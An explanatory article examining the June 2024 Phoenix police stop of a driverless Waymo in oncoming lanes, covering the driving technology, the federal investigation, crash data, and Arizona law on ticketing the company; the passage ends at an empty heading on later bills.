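# The June 2024 Phoenix police stop of a driverless Waymo in oncoming lanes

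## Driverless taxis in Phoenix before June 2024

On 19 June 2024 a police officer in Phoenix, Arizona, stopped a Waymo robotaxi that had driven into oncoming lanes beside roadworks. The car was empty, so he spoke to a Waymo support agent through the car's speakers and left without writing a ticket.

### The service in mid-2024

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. In mid-2024, riders in Phoenix could use an app to call an electric Jaguar I-Pace with nobody behind the wheel. The service ran day and night across 315 square miles, according to Waymo's 2024 page for local riders, *Redefine how you move around Phoenix*. Waymo had added 90 of those square miles that June. Its *Largest Autonomous Ride-Hail Territory in US Now Even Larger* (2024) announced the extension north to Desert Ridge, to more of Scottsdale and downtown Mesa,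 and for the first time to tribal land, that of the Salt River Pima–Maricopa Indian Community.

Waymo's ride counts combined all its cities. In May 2024 it was selling 50,000 rides a week across Phoenix, San Francisco and part of Los Angeles (Fortune, 2024). By August the weekly total had passed 100,000, and a Waymo spokesperson told NBC Connecticut that San Francisco had the most trips, so Phoenix accounted for less than half. When Waymo recalled all its cars in June 2024, after one hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley, the recall covered 672 vehicles, according to *Waymo recalls fleet of 600 self-driving cars* (Lepenski, 2024). By September 2026 Phoenix alone had more than 500 cars and 350 square miles, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) put the national fleet at about 4,000 that October.

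### Maps, sensors and roadworks

The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is engaged. It steers, brakes, monitors the road and plans each manoeuvre, and the rider only picks the destination.

The ADS uses a map prepared in advance and live data from the car's sensors. Waymo's detailed three-dimensional map records where each lane runs, which way traffic moves in it, and where the kerbs, signs and signals stand. Cameras pick up colours and lettering, radar measures the speed of moving objects, and lidar measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo says the sensors cover all directions around the car and can identify pedestrians and stop signs up to 500 metres away. The software matches the sensor data to the map to locate the car in its lane far more precisely than satellite navigation could. It then adds things that are not on the map,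 such as other cars and cyclists, predicts where they will go, and chooses a path between them.

This works well while the street stays as it was when Waymo mapped it, but temporary roadworks change it overnight. A crew may close half a road for a morning and send both directions of traffic down the other half, so a lane that the map records as westbound may be the correct one for eastbound cars. The ADS has to detect that the map is out of date, infer the current layout from cones and signs, and drive by that layout. The car enters a closed lane if the software gives the map too much weight, and it may mistake an oncoming lane for its own if the software misreads the cones.

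Traffic cones are often hard to interpret. Waymo (2023) listed the difficulties as handheld signs, cones of every colour and size, and lane changes that drivers have to make without the proper signs. It reported strong performance around construction sites but conceded that the work was unfinished. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes a typical case in which cones narrow two lanes into one, but some are out of line and others have fallen over, so it is unclear which lane is closed. A human driver would slow down and assess the whole scene.

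Federal regulators already had examples of both errors before the Phoenix stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had opened an investigation of Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system after 22 reports of unexpected driving. In a letter to the company on 23 May 2024, less than four weeks before the stop, the agency cited further incidents, including cars that drove in opposing lanes with oncoming traffic nearby and cars that drove into construction zones. The list does not include the number of trips driven, so it cannot be used to calculate how often such errors occurred.

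Two years later, Waymo's cars still had trouble with construction zones, at least on freeways. According to the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix on two days in April 2026, and seven more drove between the cones marking off a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo said the automated driving system had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. It recalled 3,871 driving systems and updated their software in June. But in November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways over repeated entries into work zones, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere, including Phoenix, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. These cases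 are weak evidence about the particular error of June 2024, because a freeway work zone at speed differs from a cone-lined city street, but they make it hard to regard that error as an isolated one.

### Rider support and remote assistance

Waymo keeps people on call for its cars in two separate roles. One is rider support, whose staff speak through the car's speakers to passengers and to anyone beside the vehicle who needs to reach the company. The Phoenix officer reached this service. The Independent's *Nobody's home* recounts that he said "Hi" at the driver's window and an automated voice answered that it was connecting him to rider support. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo gets pulled over by police*, Sergeant Brian Bower of the Phoenix police said that officers can reach the same service at any hour by pressing a help button, and that an agent can talk them through moving the car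 off the road and finding the insurance details.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), which uses the company's earlier name for remote assistance, describes how remote staff worked with the ADS a month before the stop. When the ADS meets a situation it cannot resolve, it sends a question to a human agent. The agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the sensors have detected. In Waymo's example, the ADS meets an unusual arrangement of cones at a construction site and might ask which lane they are meant to close. The agent never steers the car, but can mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The ADS checks the answer against its own data and may reject it.

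Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote assistance agents do not watch the cars continuously but respond to requests from the ADS. At roadworks, an ADS that detects uncertainty in its reading of a row of cones can get help within seconds. If it misreads the cones and detects no uncertainty, it sends no request, and no agent looks at the scene. Staffing was consistent with this design in February 2026, when about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Some of the 70 belonged to a US-based team with extra certification for work with emergency responders.

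### What the car should do when it detects police lights

The automated driving system detects sirens and flashing lights, determines where they are coming from, and prepares to slow down and yield. Waymo estimated in 2023 that its cars encountered an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles, for a total of hundreds of encounters a day. FOX 10 Phoenix reported that Waymo programs the cars to pull over safely.

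Pulling over is the right first response to both an ambulance in a hurry and a patrol car making a traffic stop. The ambulance then passes, but the patrol car stays. The word "safely" also allows for delay, since a car in a junction or a narrowed lane may have to keep moving until it finds somewhere to stop, and an officer could easily mistake this for an attempt to flee. Roadworks make the task harder still. Waymo's 2026 recall software improved the response to emergency vehicles by cars that detect they may be in a construction zone.

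Once the car has stopped, police and firefighters have a direct line to Waymo. They can also switch the vehicle to manual control and drive it out of the way, a feature the company built at first responders' request.

### How an ordinary traffic ticket works

Traffic law distinguishes parking offences from moving violations, such as running a red light, which are committed by a driver. An officer can leave a parking ticket on a car with no driver present, and the registered owner, identified by the number plate, has to pay it.

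Police normally issue a ticket for a moving violation to the person driving. The officer stops the car, asks for a driving licence, the registration and proof of insurance, and uses the licence to identify whom to charge. The officer writes the driver's name on a form with the offence, the time and place, and a deadline for responding to the court, then hands over a copy. In many states the driver signs the ticket as a promise to appear in court or pay by the deadline, not as an admission of guilt. Paying the ticket means accepting the violation, but a driver can dispute it at a hearing. A driver who ignores the ticket can lose their licence.

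The last step is the most serious for many people. The court reports the outcome to the state's licensing agency, which adds points to the driver's record for most moving violations. A driver who collects enough points within a set period has to take a course or loses their licence for a time. The points make a ticket a real penalty even for someone who can easily afford the fine.

The general definitions in Arizona's traffic code, reprinted in the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2813* (2021), describe a driver as a person who drives or physically controls a vehicle, and a driver license as something a state issues to an individual. They count the payment of a fine as a conviction. A driver whose license the state has revoked must show twelve months without a traffic violation to get it back.

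An officer who approaches an empty robotaxi can trace its number plate to Waymo, which owns its cars. But the officer cannot complete the ordinary ticketing procedure, because there is no driving licence to copy a name from, nobody in the car to take or sign the ticket, and no personal driving record to add points to.

### How Arizona opened its roads

Arizona allowed self-driving cars by order of the governor years before it had a statute about them. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed Executive Order 2015-09, which told state agencies to take the steps needed to support the testing and operation of such cars on public roads. He followed it in March 2018 with Executive Order 2018-04, to reflect advancements in technology and testing, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. *HB 2813*, the Arizona House of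 Representatives' official summary of the later bill, explains that the second order covered cars that could drive with no human ready to take over and made all of them subject to the state's existing traffic laws. That May the Department of Public Safety, the state police, issued a protocol on how officers and driverless cars should interact.

House Bill 2813 turned much of the 2018 order into law. The House passed it by 59 votes to none and the Senate by 26 to one, and the governor signed it on 24 March 2021. Under the act, a "fully autonomous vehicle" is one whose ADS can drive without a human on standby, and it may use public roads with no driver once the operator has made two filings.

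The first is a law enforcement interaction plan, in which the operator tells police how to deal with its vehicles. The operator sends it to both the transportation department and the Department of Public Safety, and it must cover every element of the 2018 protocol.

The second is a written statement to the transportation department, in which the operator acknowledges four things:

- The vehicle meets federal safety standards, or has an exemption from them.
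- If the ADS fails and can no longer drive, the vehicle will reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a safe state such as a complete stop.
- The vehicle is capable of obeying Arizona's traffic laws, and the operator may receive a citation if it does not.
- The vehicle satisfies the state's rules on title, registration, licensing and insurance.

These are declarations, and the act does not provide for a driving test or permit before the cars start work. According to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*, an operator that fails to file risks an immediate cease-and-desist letter, which holds until it files. The act also bars counties, cities and towns from putting any tax, fee or other requirement on autonomous vehicles or their operators, apart from fees and pick-up arrangements at airports. This ban applied to the city of Phoenix,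 whose police would have to stop the cars.

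## The stop on 19 June 2024 and Waymo's explanation

Phoenix police recorded the stop on the officer's body camera and in their dispatch records, and Waymo later gave reporters a short statement. Most accounts draw on one report in the Arizona Republic, the city's daily newspaper, which published the police footage on its website, AZCentral, in early July 2024 and quoted the dispatch records. By then someone had posted a photograph on Reddit of the officer trying to pull the car over, which caught the attention of local media, according to IoT World Today's *Phoenix Police Officer Bemused After Pulling Over Driverless Waymo Taxi* (2024).

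### From the wrong lane to the parking lot

Just after 11am, the officer saw a Waymo driving east in the westbound lanes beside roadworks, near Seventh Avenue and West Osborn Road. Seventh Avenue runs north to south, so the car was presumably on Osborn. It had no passengers, and IoT World Today reported that no other vehicle was involved. After the officer switched on his lights, the car continued into the intersection, then pulled into a parking lot and stopped.

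The published footage lasts about two and a half minutes, according to The Verge's *Police pulled over a Waymo car for driving in the oncoming lane*. The officer walks up to the car, finds nobody inside and reaches rider support. He tells the agent, "Your car here drove into oncoming lanes of traffic," and calls this "real bad". A passer-by comes over to see whether there is a passenger. "So I light it up and it takes off in the intersection," the officer explains, and laughs. The Independent reported that the agent says he will review video of the incident. A Waymo employee eventually came to help, according to IoT World Today.

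The footage is good evidence of what the officer said shortly afterwards but weaker evidence of how the car drove. Most outlets describe only his approach to the car and the conversations beside it. TechCrunch's *Waymo robotaxi pulled over by Phoenix police* reported that the video also shows the car weaving in traffic before it reached the parking lot, but relied on the dispatch records for the claim that the car ran a red light.

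Those dispatch records are the only known source for the claim that the car ran a red light. Putman's *BWC*, on the police site Police1, relays the Republic's finding that the entries describe a car that drove into oncoming traffic, ran a red light and "freaked out". IoT World Today attributes the phrase "freaked out" to the officer, and dispatch entries are usually brief notes of what an officer reports by radio. These entries therefore probably repeat his account and are not independent evidence from a second witness.

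Another entry reads "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER". This was how police explained at the time why they had not issued a ticket, but it does not establish whether the officer could lawfully have cited Waymo. Police confirmed to The Independent that they had cited nobody.

### Waymo's account

Waymo did not dispute that its car had driven on the wrong side of the road. The Independent printed the fullest version of Waymo's statement, and spokesperson Chris Bonelli gave The Verge a similar account with a clearer order of events.

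Waymo said the car had "encountered inconsistent construction signage". This is plausible, because crews do put out contradictory signs and cones. But Waymo did not identify the signs or describe the contradiction, so outsiders could not check its claim against photographs of the junction or the contractor's traffic plan. Confusing signs would also explain only part of the error. They could make the ADS uncertain about which lane was open, but a cautious driver who is uncertain can slow down or stop before entering an oncoming lane.

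Waymo described the lane as "unoccupied" and said the car had entered it "briefly". If the lane was empty, the car broke a traffic rule without putting anyone in immediate danger. The officer's recorded remarks do not contradict this, since he mentions oncoming lanes but no near miss. However, FOX 10 Phoenix paraphrased Waymo as saying that the car "had to impede oncoming traffic". Both versions can be true only if the lane was empty when the car entered and other vehicles arrived later.

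There was time for that to happen. Waymo said that something had blocked the car from returning to the correct lane for about 30 seconds, but did not say what. It also did not say whether the car was moving or standing still during that time. News outlets filled the gap in different ways:

- FOX 10 Phoenix reported, without quoting Waymo directly, that the officer had blocked the car.
- heise online's *Wrong-way driver* attributed the obstruction to the roadworks signs.
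- IoT World Today and The Verge placed the obstruction before the officer pulled in behind the car.

The last version best fits Bonelli's account. A patrol car behind the Waymo could have stopped it from reversing, but would not by itself have kept it from moving sideways into its own lane, as a row of cones or a queue of cars could have. FOX 10's wording would make the officer partly responsible for the time the car spent facing oncoming traffic, but a single paraphrase is weak evidence for that. Putman's order of events is slightly different. In his account, the officer began the stop during the 30 seconds, so the car may already have been stuck when the officer arrived.

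Waymo and the police differ most over what happened next. According to Waymo, the car moved forward a short distance "in an effort to clear the intersection" and pulled into the next available parking lot. Waymo's statement does not mention a red light. Both accounts can be true if the car was waiting on the wrong side of the road before the junction and then crossed on red to find somewhere to stop. If it was already inside the junction when the light turned red, moving on was the right thing to do, and the dispatch entry is misleading. Neither side has said where the car was at that moment, and the officer's description of a car that "takes off in the intersection" fits either case.

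Waymo's figure of about one minute is also ambiguous. The Independent applied it to the traffic stop, but The Verge quoted Bonelli as saying that "the entire event" took that long. The figure cannot cover the whole encounter, because the published footage is more than twice as long. It could cover the driving, with 30 seconds in the wrong lane and perhaps another 30 to reach the parking lot.

The statement also doesn't explain why the ADS drove in the oncoming lane. The software may have misclassified the lane as its own, or it may have classified the lane correctly and planned a path through it to get around an obstruction, as human drivers sometimes do. Engineers would fix these two faults in different ways.

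Waymo also did not say whether remote assistance was involved. A remote agent may have suggested a path or marked a lane as closed, in which case a person contributed to the error. If the ADS never requested help, it may have assigned high confidence to a wrong reading of the road. The request may also have come after the error, during the 30 seconds when the car was stuck. Logs and video from the car could settle most of these questions, but Waymo released neither with its statement. The rider support agent had mentioned video that he could review.

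### The federal investigation

When the Phoenix car went into the wrong lane, NHTSA was already asking Waymo for records of this kind about other incidents. On 13 May 2024 it had opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24016), the first stage of a vehicle defect investigation. NHTSA's opening document, *ODI Resume* (2024), estimated that the investigation covered 444 cars. It was based on 22 reports, of which 17 involved crashes and none involved injuries.

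Waymo had reported the crashes under a federal order that covers collisions by automated vehicles. NHTSA found the other cases, including those with cars in opposing lanes, in publicly available reports. By 23 May the agency had added nine incidents, bringing the total to 31. The list in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) includes links to posts on Reddit, X, YouTube and Instagram. One post showed a Waymo in San Francisco using an opposing lane to overtake vulnerable road users, and another showed a car in an opposing lane as it tried to enter traffic.

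For each possible traffic violation without a crash, NHTSA demanded video from at least 30 seconds before the violation until at least 30 seconds after it. It also asked for video of any remote assistance, a reconstruction of the ADS's planned paths, and a brief explanation of its decisions. The same material for the Phoenix stop would resolve most of the open questions about it, but this request covered only the 31 listed incidents, all of which happened before the stop.

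In a second, much broader letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), sent on 11 June, NHTSA asked about every incident from 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2024 in which Waymo knew of an allegation of certain kinds of driving, including inappropriate driving in opposing lanes, unauthorised driving in construction zones, and any actual or likely violation that police had reported to the company. The Phoenix stop took place eight days later and appears to meet all of these descriptions, since the officer told Waymo's agent what the car had done.

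For each incident, Waymo had to give the time, the coordinates, the likely causes and the position of any relevant signs or signals. NHTSA also asked how the company decides when a car may use an opposing lane, and how it limits the effect of signs and signals that have been moved since it mapped the street. The deadline was 6 August, according to MLex's *Waymo asked for more information in US traffic agency investigation* (2024).

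Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported that NHTSA closed the case in July 2025 without further action, citing two Waymo recalls and its own analysis of the data. By then the agency had 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The other 258, about 70%, were cases of unexpected driving without a crash. Both letters predate the Phoenix stop, and the coverage of the closing gives only totals, so it is not known whether Waymo included the stop in its reply or whether investigators looked at it.

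Both recalls addressed collisions with objects, so they do not suggest that the investigation led to a remedy for wrong-way driving. One followed the collision with a utility pole in May 2024. The other dealt with collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, for which Waymo had updated the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E034*. Closing the investigation did not clear Waymo of the individual traffic violations, because the purpose of a defect investigation is to determine whether a product is unsafe.

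### The construction-zone recall of June 2026

Two years later, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems over a problem that also involved roadworks, but on freeways. After the six Phoenix incidents in April 2026, a company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the cars' response to closures, according to its filing with NHTSA. The committee restricted freeway driving again after the seven Bay Area incidents in May, and Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

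None of the 13 incidents caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade said the car he was riding in sped through a construction zone in May while police chased it, and that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

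When Waymo described the defect, it blamed its own software and did not mention inconsistent signs. This makes it harder to assume that inconsistent signs alone explain the 2024 incident.

But the recall does not identify the fault behind the earlier incident. The freeway cars entered areas closed to traffic, whereas the Phoenix car drove against traffic on a city street. Waymo also limited the recall to cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. If it had found the same defect on ordinary streets, it would have had no reason to exclude cars that drove only there. The new software slows the car when it may be in a construction zone, which might have helped on Osborn Road, but the filing does not mention wrong-way driving.

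### Crash rates and traffic violations

When FOX 10 Phoenix asked about the potential for errors, Waymo replied that its cars were "three-and-a-half times more likely to avoid crashes" than humans. The company has much more data now. Waymo puts its total at 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix. Across its five main service areas, it reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The reductions in Phoenix are somewhat smaller:

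| Type of crash in Phoenix | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.32 | 77% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.10 | 90% lower |

Waymo made these calculations itself, comparing the crashes it must report to NHTSA with human crashes taken from police reports. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because people don't report many of them. It also adjusts the human figures to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

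Waymo's claim that its cars crash less than people do is well supported, including by an independent study. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall and 76% lower in Phoenix. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

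The crash figures don't measure how often the cars break traffic law. Waymo counts a crash only if it meets the federal reporting rules, which concern damage, injury and death. The Phoenix car spent half a minute in the wrong lane on Osborn Road but hit nothing, so the statistics count its trip as miles driven without a crash.

Low crash rates put some limit on the harm from such violations, because if Waymo's cars often drove into occupied oncoming lanes, they would probably have some serious crashes. But the evidence is weakest for head-on crashes, the type that wrong-way driving is most likely to cause. Waymo reports nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected from human drivers, a difference that is not statistically significant. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, the corresponding figures are 12 and 241. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault,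 so some of the nine may have happened because a human driver crossed into the Waymo's lane.

Comparing how well Waymo's cars and human drivers obey the law would require the number of violations per mile for both. Traffic tickets are a poor substitute. Police see only a fraction of human offences, and the Phoenix officer who saw a Waymo on the wrong side of the road did not write a ticket.

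## Who could have been ticketed under Arizona law

Arizona law had allowed police to cite the operator of a driverless vehicle since at least September 2021, so the officer in the Phoenix stop could have ticketed the company behind the car. A common account of the stop is that the officer had nobody to ticket. The gamestartup article *Phoenix police pulled over a Waymo car driving into oncoming traffic*, a copy of a PCMag story, says that officers cannot give tickets to self-driving vehicles. This is true only of the car itself, which has no money and cannot answer to a court.

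### The ADS as driver and the company as recipient

The rule is in section 28-9702 of the Arizona Revised Statutes, part of the 2021 act. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* covers the absence of a driver in two places.

Subsection E treats the ADS, while it is engaged, as the driver "for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic law, so a court can ask whether the ADS drove as the law requires a driver to drive. Many traffic rules apply to a person who drives, and without subsection E an operator could argue that a car with nobody at the wheel cannot break them. The subsection also exempts the ADS from chapter 8 of the transportation code, which covers driving licences and schools for traffic offenders.

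Subsection E does not make the ADS pay any penalty, but subsection C(2)(c) requires whoever files the written statement to acknowledge that the filer "may be issued a traffic citation or other applicable penalty" if the vehicle breaks traffic law. The filer can be a company. The state police's *Law Enforcement Protocol for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) defines "person" to include corporations, even where the word refers to someone who has broken a law.

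Subsection E determines whether an offence took place, and subsection C(2)(c) determines who gets the ticket. Police would have little basis to ticket anyone else connected with a trip. A rider is not the driver while the ADS is engaged, although police can cite an adult travelling with an unbelted child, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the 2021 act. Rider support agents only talk to people, and remote assistance agents do not steer. An officer also could not have cited Waymo just for sending out a car with nobody in it, because under section 28-9707, *Traffic or motor vehicle laws; autonomous vehicles*, no traffic law may require a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle that complies with the state's rules for such vehicles.

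### Whether an acknowledgement creates a duty

An acknowledgement in a filing is an unusual way to make someone liable. The general penalty provision, reproduced in Justia's *28-1521. Violation; civil penalty* (2023), applies to "a person who violates" the traffic rules. Under subsection E the driver is the ADS, which is not a person, and nothing in section 28-9702 makes the filer the violator. Waymo could therefore argue that it had accepted only that police might send it a ticket, not that it was responsible for the offence.

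The state could respond that the acknowledgement would have no practical effect if a court could never hold the filer responsible, and courts are reluctant to read a law that way. The words "or other applicable penalty" also suggest that legislators expected the filer to bear the consequences. The state's reading seems stronger, but no Arizona court is known to have ruled on the point.

Two other gaps matter less for Waymo. First, a company that never files its statement hasn't made the acknowledgment in it. The transportation department can order the company to stop operating, but police who wanted to ticket it for running a red light before that order would have to rely on the general law. Second, one company may own a car that another operates. The 2018 protocol tells officers to cite the registered owner, whereas the 2021 act points to whoever filed the statement. Waymo owns its cars,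 so both rules should lead to the same company or to closely related ones.

### A ticket for the 19 June stop

The obvious charge was driving on the wrong side of the road. Section 28-721, *Driving on right side of roadway*, requires drivers to keep to the right half of any road that is wide enough, with four exceptions. One exception applies when the right half is closed for construction or repair, so the charge could have depended on the layout of the roadworks on Osborn Road.

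If the eastbound side was open, the exception did not apply. Waymo's account suggests that it was open, since the company said something had kept the car from returning to the correct lane. Inconsistent signs are not among the exceptions, although a judge might have been sympathetic. But the crew may have closed the eastbound side and moved both directions of traffic onto the westbound half. In that case, the car was allowed on that half but was in the wrong lane within it. Police could have cited failure to obey a traffic control device instead, but they would have needed to show which sign or marking the car had disobeyed.

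The second likely charge was running a red light. Section 28-645, *Traffic control signal legend*, requires traffic facing a steady red light to stop before entering the intersection. The rule applies to "vehicular traffic", so it covers a driverless car even without subsection E. The officer would have had to testify that the light was red when the car entered, because a car already in the intersection when the light changes does not commit this offence.

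A third charge was possible under Arizona's rule against driving on the left within 100 feet of an intersection or while crossing one, as worded in Justia's *28-726. Limitations on driving to left of roadway center* (2010). Arizona's separate offence of wrong-way driving would not have applied because it covers only controlled-access highways, according to the City of Phoenix's *Fine Payment*.

These violations are all civil matters under section 28-1591, *Traffic violations; civil matters; service*, unless the law on an offence makes it a crime. Nobody at Waymo would have faced arrest or a criminal record.

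**Serving the ticket.** The ticket would have named Waymo and listed the address it keeps on file with the state's Motor Vehicle Division. Under section 28-1593, *Service of uniform traffic ticket and complaint*, police can hand a copy to the person charged or use any method that the rules of civil procedure allow. They can also use certified mail, but only for violations investigated together with an accident, and this stop did not involve an accident. Under the 2018 protocol, officers are to send tickets by e-mail or post. Section 28-1593 does not mention e-mail, so Waymo might have been able to object on procedural grounds to a ticket that an officer only e-mailed.

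Handing the ticket to a company representative would have been safer. A Waymo employee came to help after the stop, and the officer, if still there, could have given it to that employee. Waymo might have disputed whether a roadside worker could accept legal papers on its behalf, but it would have had little reason to contest a small fine.

The officer did not have to decide on the spot. Section 28-1592, *Commencement of action; original citation changes*, allows 60 days to issue a ticket when there has been no accident, so Phoenix police had until about 18 August. When the body-camera footage came out in early July, they still had roughly six weeks to cite Waymo.

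A company can respond to a traffic ticket without sending anyone to court. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Order Amending the Rules of Court Procedure* (2021) allows a defendant to admit the violation by returning a signed form with the payment, or to deny it in writing and ask for a hearing. A lawyer can do either. Some of the rules assume a human driver, though. For example, a defendant who wants to take part by telephone has to send the court a copy of a driving licence or identity card.

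At a hearing, the state would have had to show that the violation more likely than not occurred. The formal rules of evidence do not apply, so the officer's testimony might have been enough. If no witness for the state had appeared, the court would normally have dismissed the case. A hearing might not have explained the error, because each side can demand evidence from the other beforehand only in extraordinary circumstances. The state would probably have seen the car's logs only if Waymo had chosen to rely on them.

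The fine would have been a few hundred dollars. Section 28-1598, *Maximum civil penalty*, caps the penalty for each violation at $250 before surcharges. The nearest detailed price list, the neighbouring City of Mesa's *Civil Traffic Sanction Schedule* (2026), sets a charge of $265.25 for running a red light and the same for driving on the wrong side, including surcharges. Mesa adds a court fee of $37.50 per case, so a ticket for both offences would cost $568. The Maricopa County Justice Courts, which serve the county around Phoenix, list a penalty of $182 for running a red light.

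### Penalties that need a human driver

A red-light offence adds two points to a human driver's record, according to the City of Phoenix's *What is a Red Light Camera Enforcement Program?*. The state then orders the driver to attend traffic survival school and suspends the driving privilege of anyone who does not complete it.

None of this works against Waymo, because an ADS has no driving licence. The red-light law orders "the person" found responsible to attend the school, and an official who read it literally might send that order to the company. But there would be no driver to attend and no driving privilege to suspend.

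Without points, repeat offences are not treated more seriously, and Waymo would pay about the same for its tenth ticket as for its first. This gap matters more for a fleet than for one driver, because a software fault can produce the same violation in hundreds of cars.

Ignoring a ticket could have much worse consequences for Waymo than for most drivers. The court would enter a default judgment and could add fees of $49 and $40. Phoenix also warns that it may block the renewal of any Arizona vehicle registration in the defendant's name. Most people have only one or two cars registered, but Waymo has hundreds in the state, so a block could in time stop its service.

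### What the police said they could do

Phoenix police gave two different accounts of their powers in 2024. In January, Repairer Driven News' *Police departments aren’t ticketing fully autonomous cars* (2024) quoted a Phoenix police spokesperson as saying that citing the company was "not feasible", according to techyes' *Phoenix waymo car pulled over traffic stop oncoming lane police*, a copy of The Verge's report on the June stop. After the stop, the department told FOX 10 Phoenix that it can cite Waymo but does not often need to.

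Arizona's rules on who can be ticketed did not change between the two statements. The department may have meant in January that it had the legal power but no workable procedure, for instance because its ticketing forms required a driving licence. That would also fit the dispatch note. However, the quotation is only two words, "not feasible", and could equally reflect a spokesperson's misunderstanding of the law.

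Police in neighbouring Tempe had already explained how an officer could ticket a Waymo. At least some weeks before the June stop, 12News, a Phoenix television station, covered a video that had spread on social media. It showed a Waymo trying to turn left onto Rural Road, just north of US Highway 60. Cars waiting at the light blocked its way, and it paused, then turned into oncoming traffic. Tempe police said that if an officer stops a Waymo and decides to write a ticket, a Waymo roadside assistant comes to collect the ticket. The state transportation department told the station that police can cite the car's owner. 12News did not report that Tempe police had stopped or cited the car in the video.

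Tempe's account is the best evidence that police could practically ticket Waymo in June 2024, because Tempe's officers worked under the same state law and dealt with the same company. It also shows that an officer who wants to hand over the ticket has to wait for someone to arrive, and may decide that a minor violation by an empty car is not worth the time.

There is no public count of the moving-violation tickets Arizona police have issued to Waymo, and no known report of one since 2024. Police in Austin, Texas, told Axios that they had issued six to driverless cars (*Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles*, 2026). Phoenix's statement that it does not often need to cite Waymo could mean a handful of tickets or none.

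### The state police protocol

The Arizona Legislature's *28-9703. Department of public safety; law enforcement protocols* requires the state police to maintain a protocol for dealing with fully autonomous vehicles. The protocol must include guidelines on how operators give officers contact details "for insurance and citation purposes", which is further evidence that legislators expected police to write tickets. The state police may revise the protocol after consulting the companies that have filed written statements, but the Arizona Department of Transportation still refers operators to the May 2018 version.

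That version expressly allows an officer to cite the registered owner when a driverless car breaks a traffic law and causes a collision, and it requires citations for missing registration or insurance. It has no equivalent provision for a car that drives on the wrong side of the road and hits nothing, which was the situation the Phoenix officer faced. Its general instructions cover traffic violations and the sending of citations, so it does not forbid such a ticket. But an officer who consulted the protocol at the scene would have had to work this out from two general passages.

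The protocol also lists what a company's law enforcement interaction plan must contain, such as how to reach a support specialist and how to move or tow the vehicle, but not how to deliver a ticket. It does not mention the written statement either, so an officer reading the protocol would not learn that the company has acknowledged that police may cite it. A short revision could fix both problems without a new law.

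### The power to restrict or suspend vehicles

Arizona does have a sanction that could take the place of losing a licence. Under Justia's *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025), the transportation department can suspend an autonomous vehicle's registration or restrict how it operates. The procedure has several stages:

1. The department needs evidence that a vehicle is probably not in safe mechanical condition and probably endangers people on the road. It can then ask the owner and the filer of the written statement for information.
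2. If the answers do not change its mind, it can send a notice of intent to suspend or restrict the vehicle, with its reasons.
3. The company has to certify by a deadline that it has dealt with the problem, and explain how.
4. The suspension or restriction takes effect only if the company misses the deadline or the department finds the certification untrue. The department must lift it once it receives the required certification.

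A company that disputes the finding has ten days to ask for a hearing, and can then go to court.

Traffic violations do not trigger this procedure, however many there are. The department could use them as evidence of danger, but it would also have to show that the vehicle was not in safe mechanical condition. A car that misreads a row of cones may have brakes, tyres and steering that work properly. Waymo could argue that faulty software is not a mechanical problem. The department could respond that the section lists "adjustments made to the automated driving system" as a possible correction, which would make little sense if the section did not cover software.

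The wording also refers to "an autonomous vehicle" in the singular, which suits a car with a broken sensor better than an error that every car running the same software might make. Apart from the cease-and-desist letter for missing filings and the separate rules for commercial vehicles, this process is the department's only way to suspend or restrict an autonomous vehicle for safety reasons. One empty car in the wrong lane for half a minute would probably not have been enough to start it.

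### The bills of 2025 and 2026

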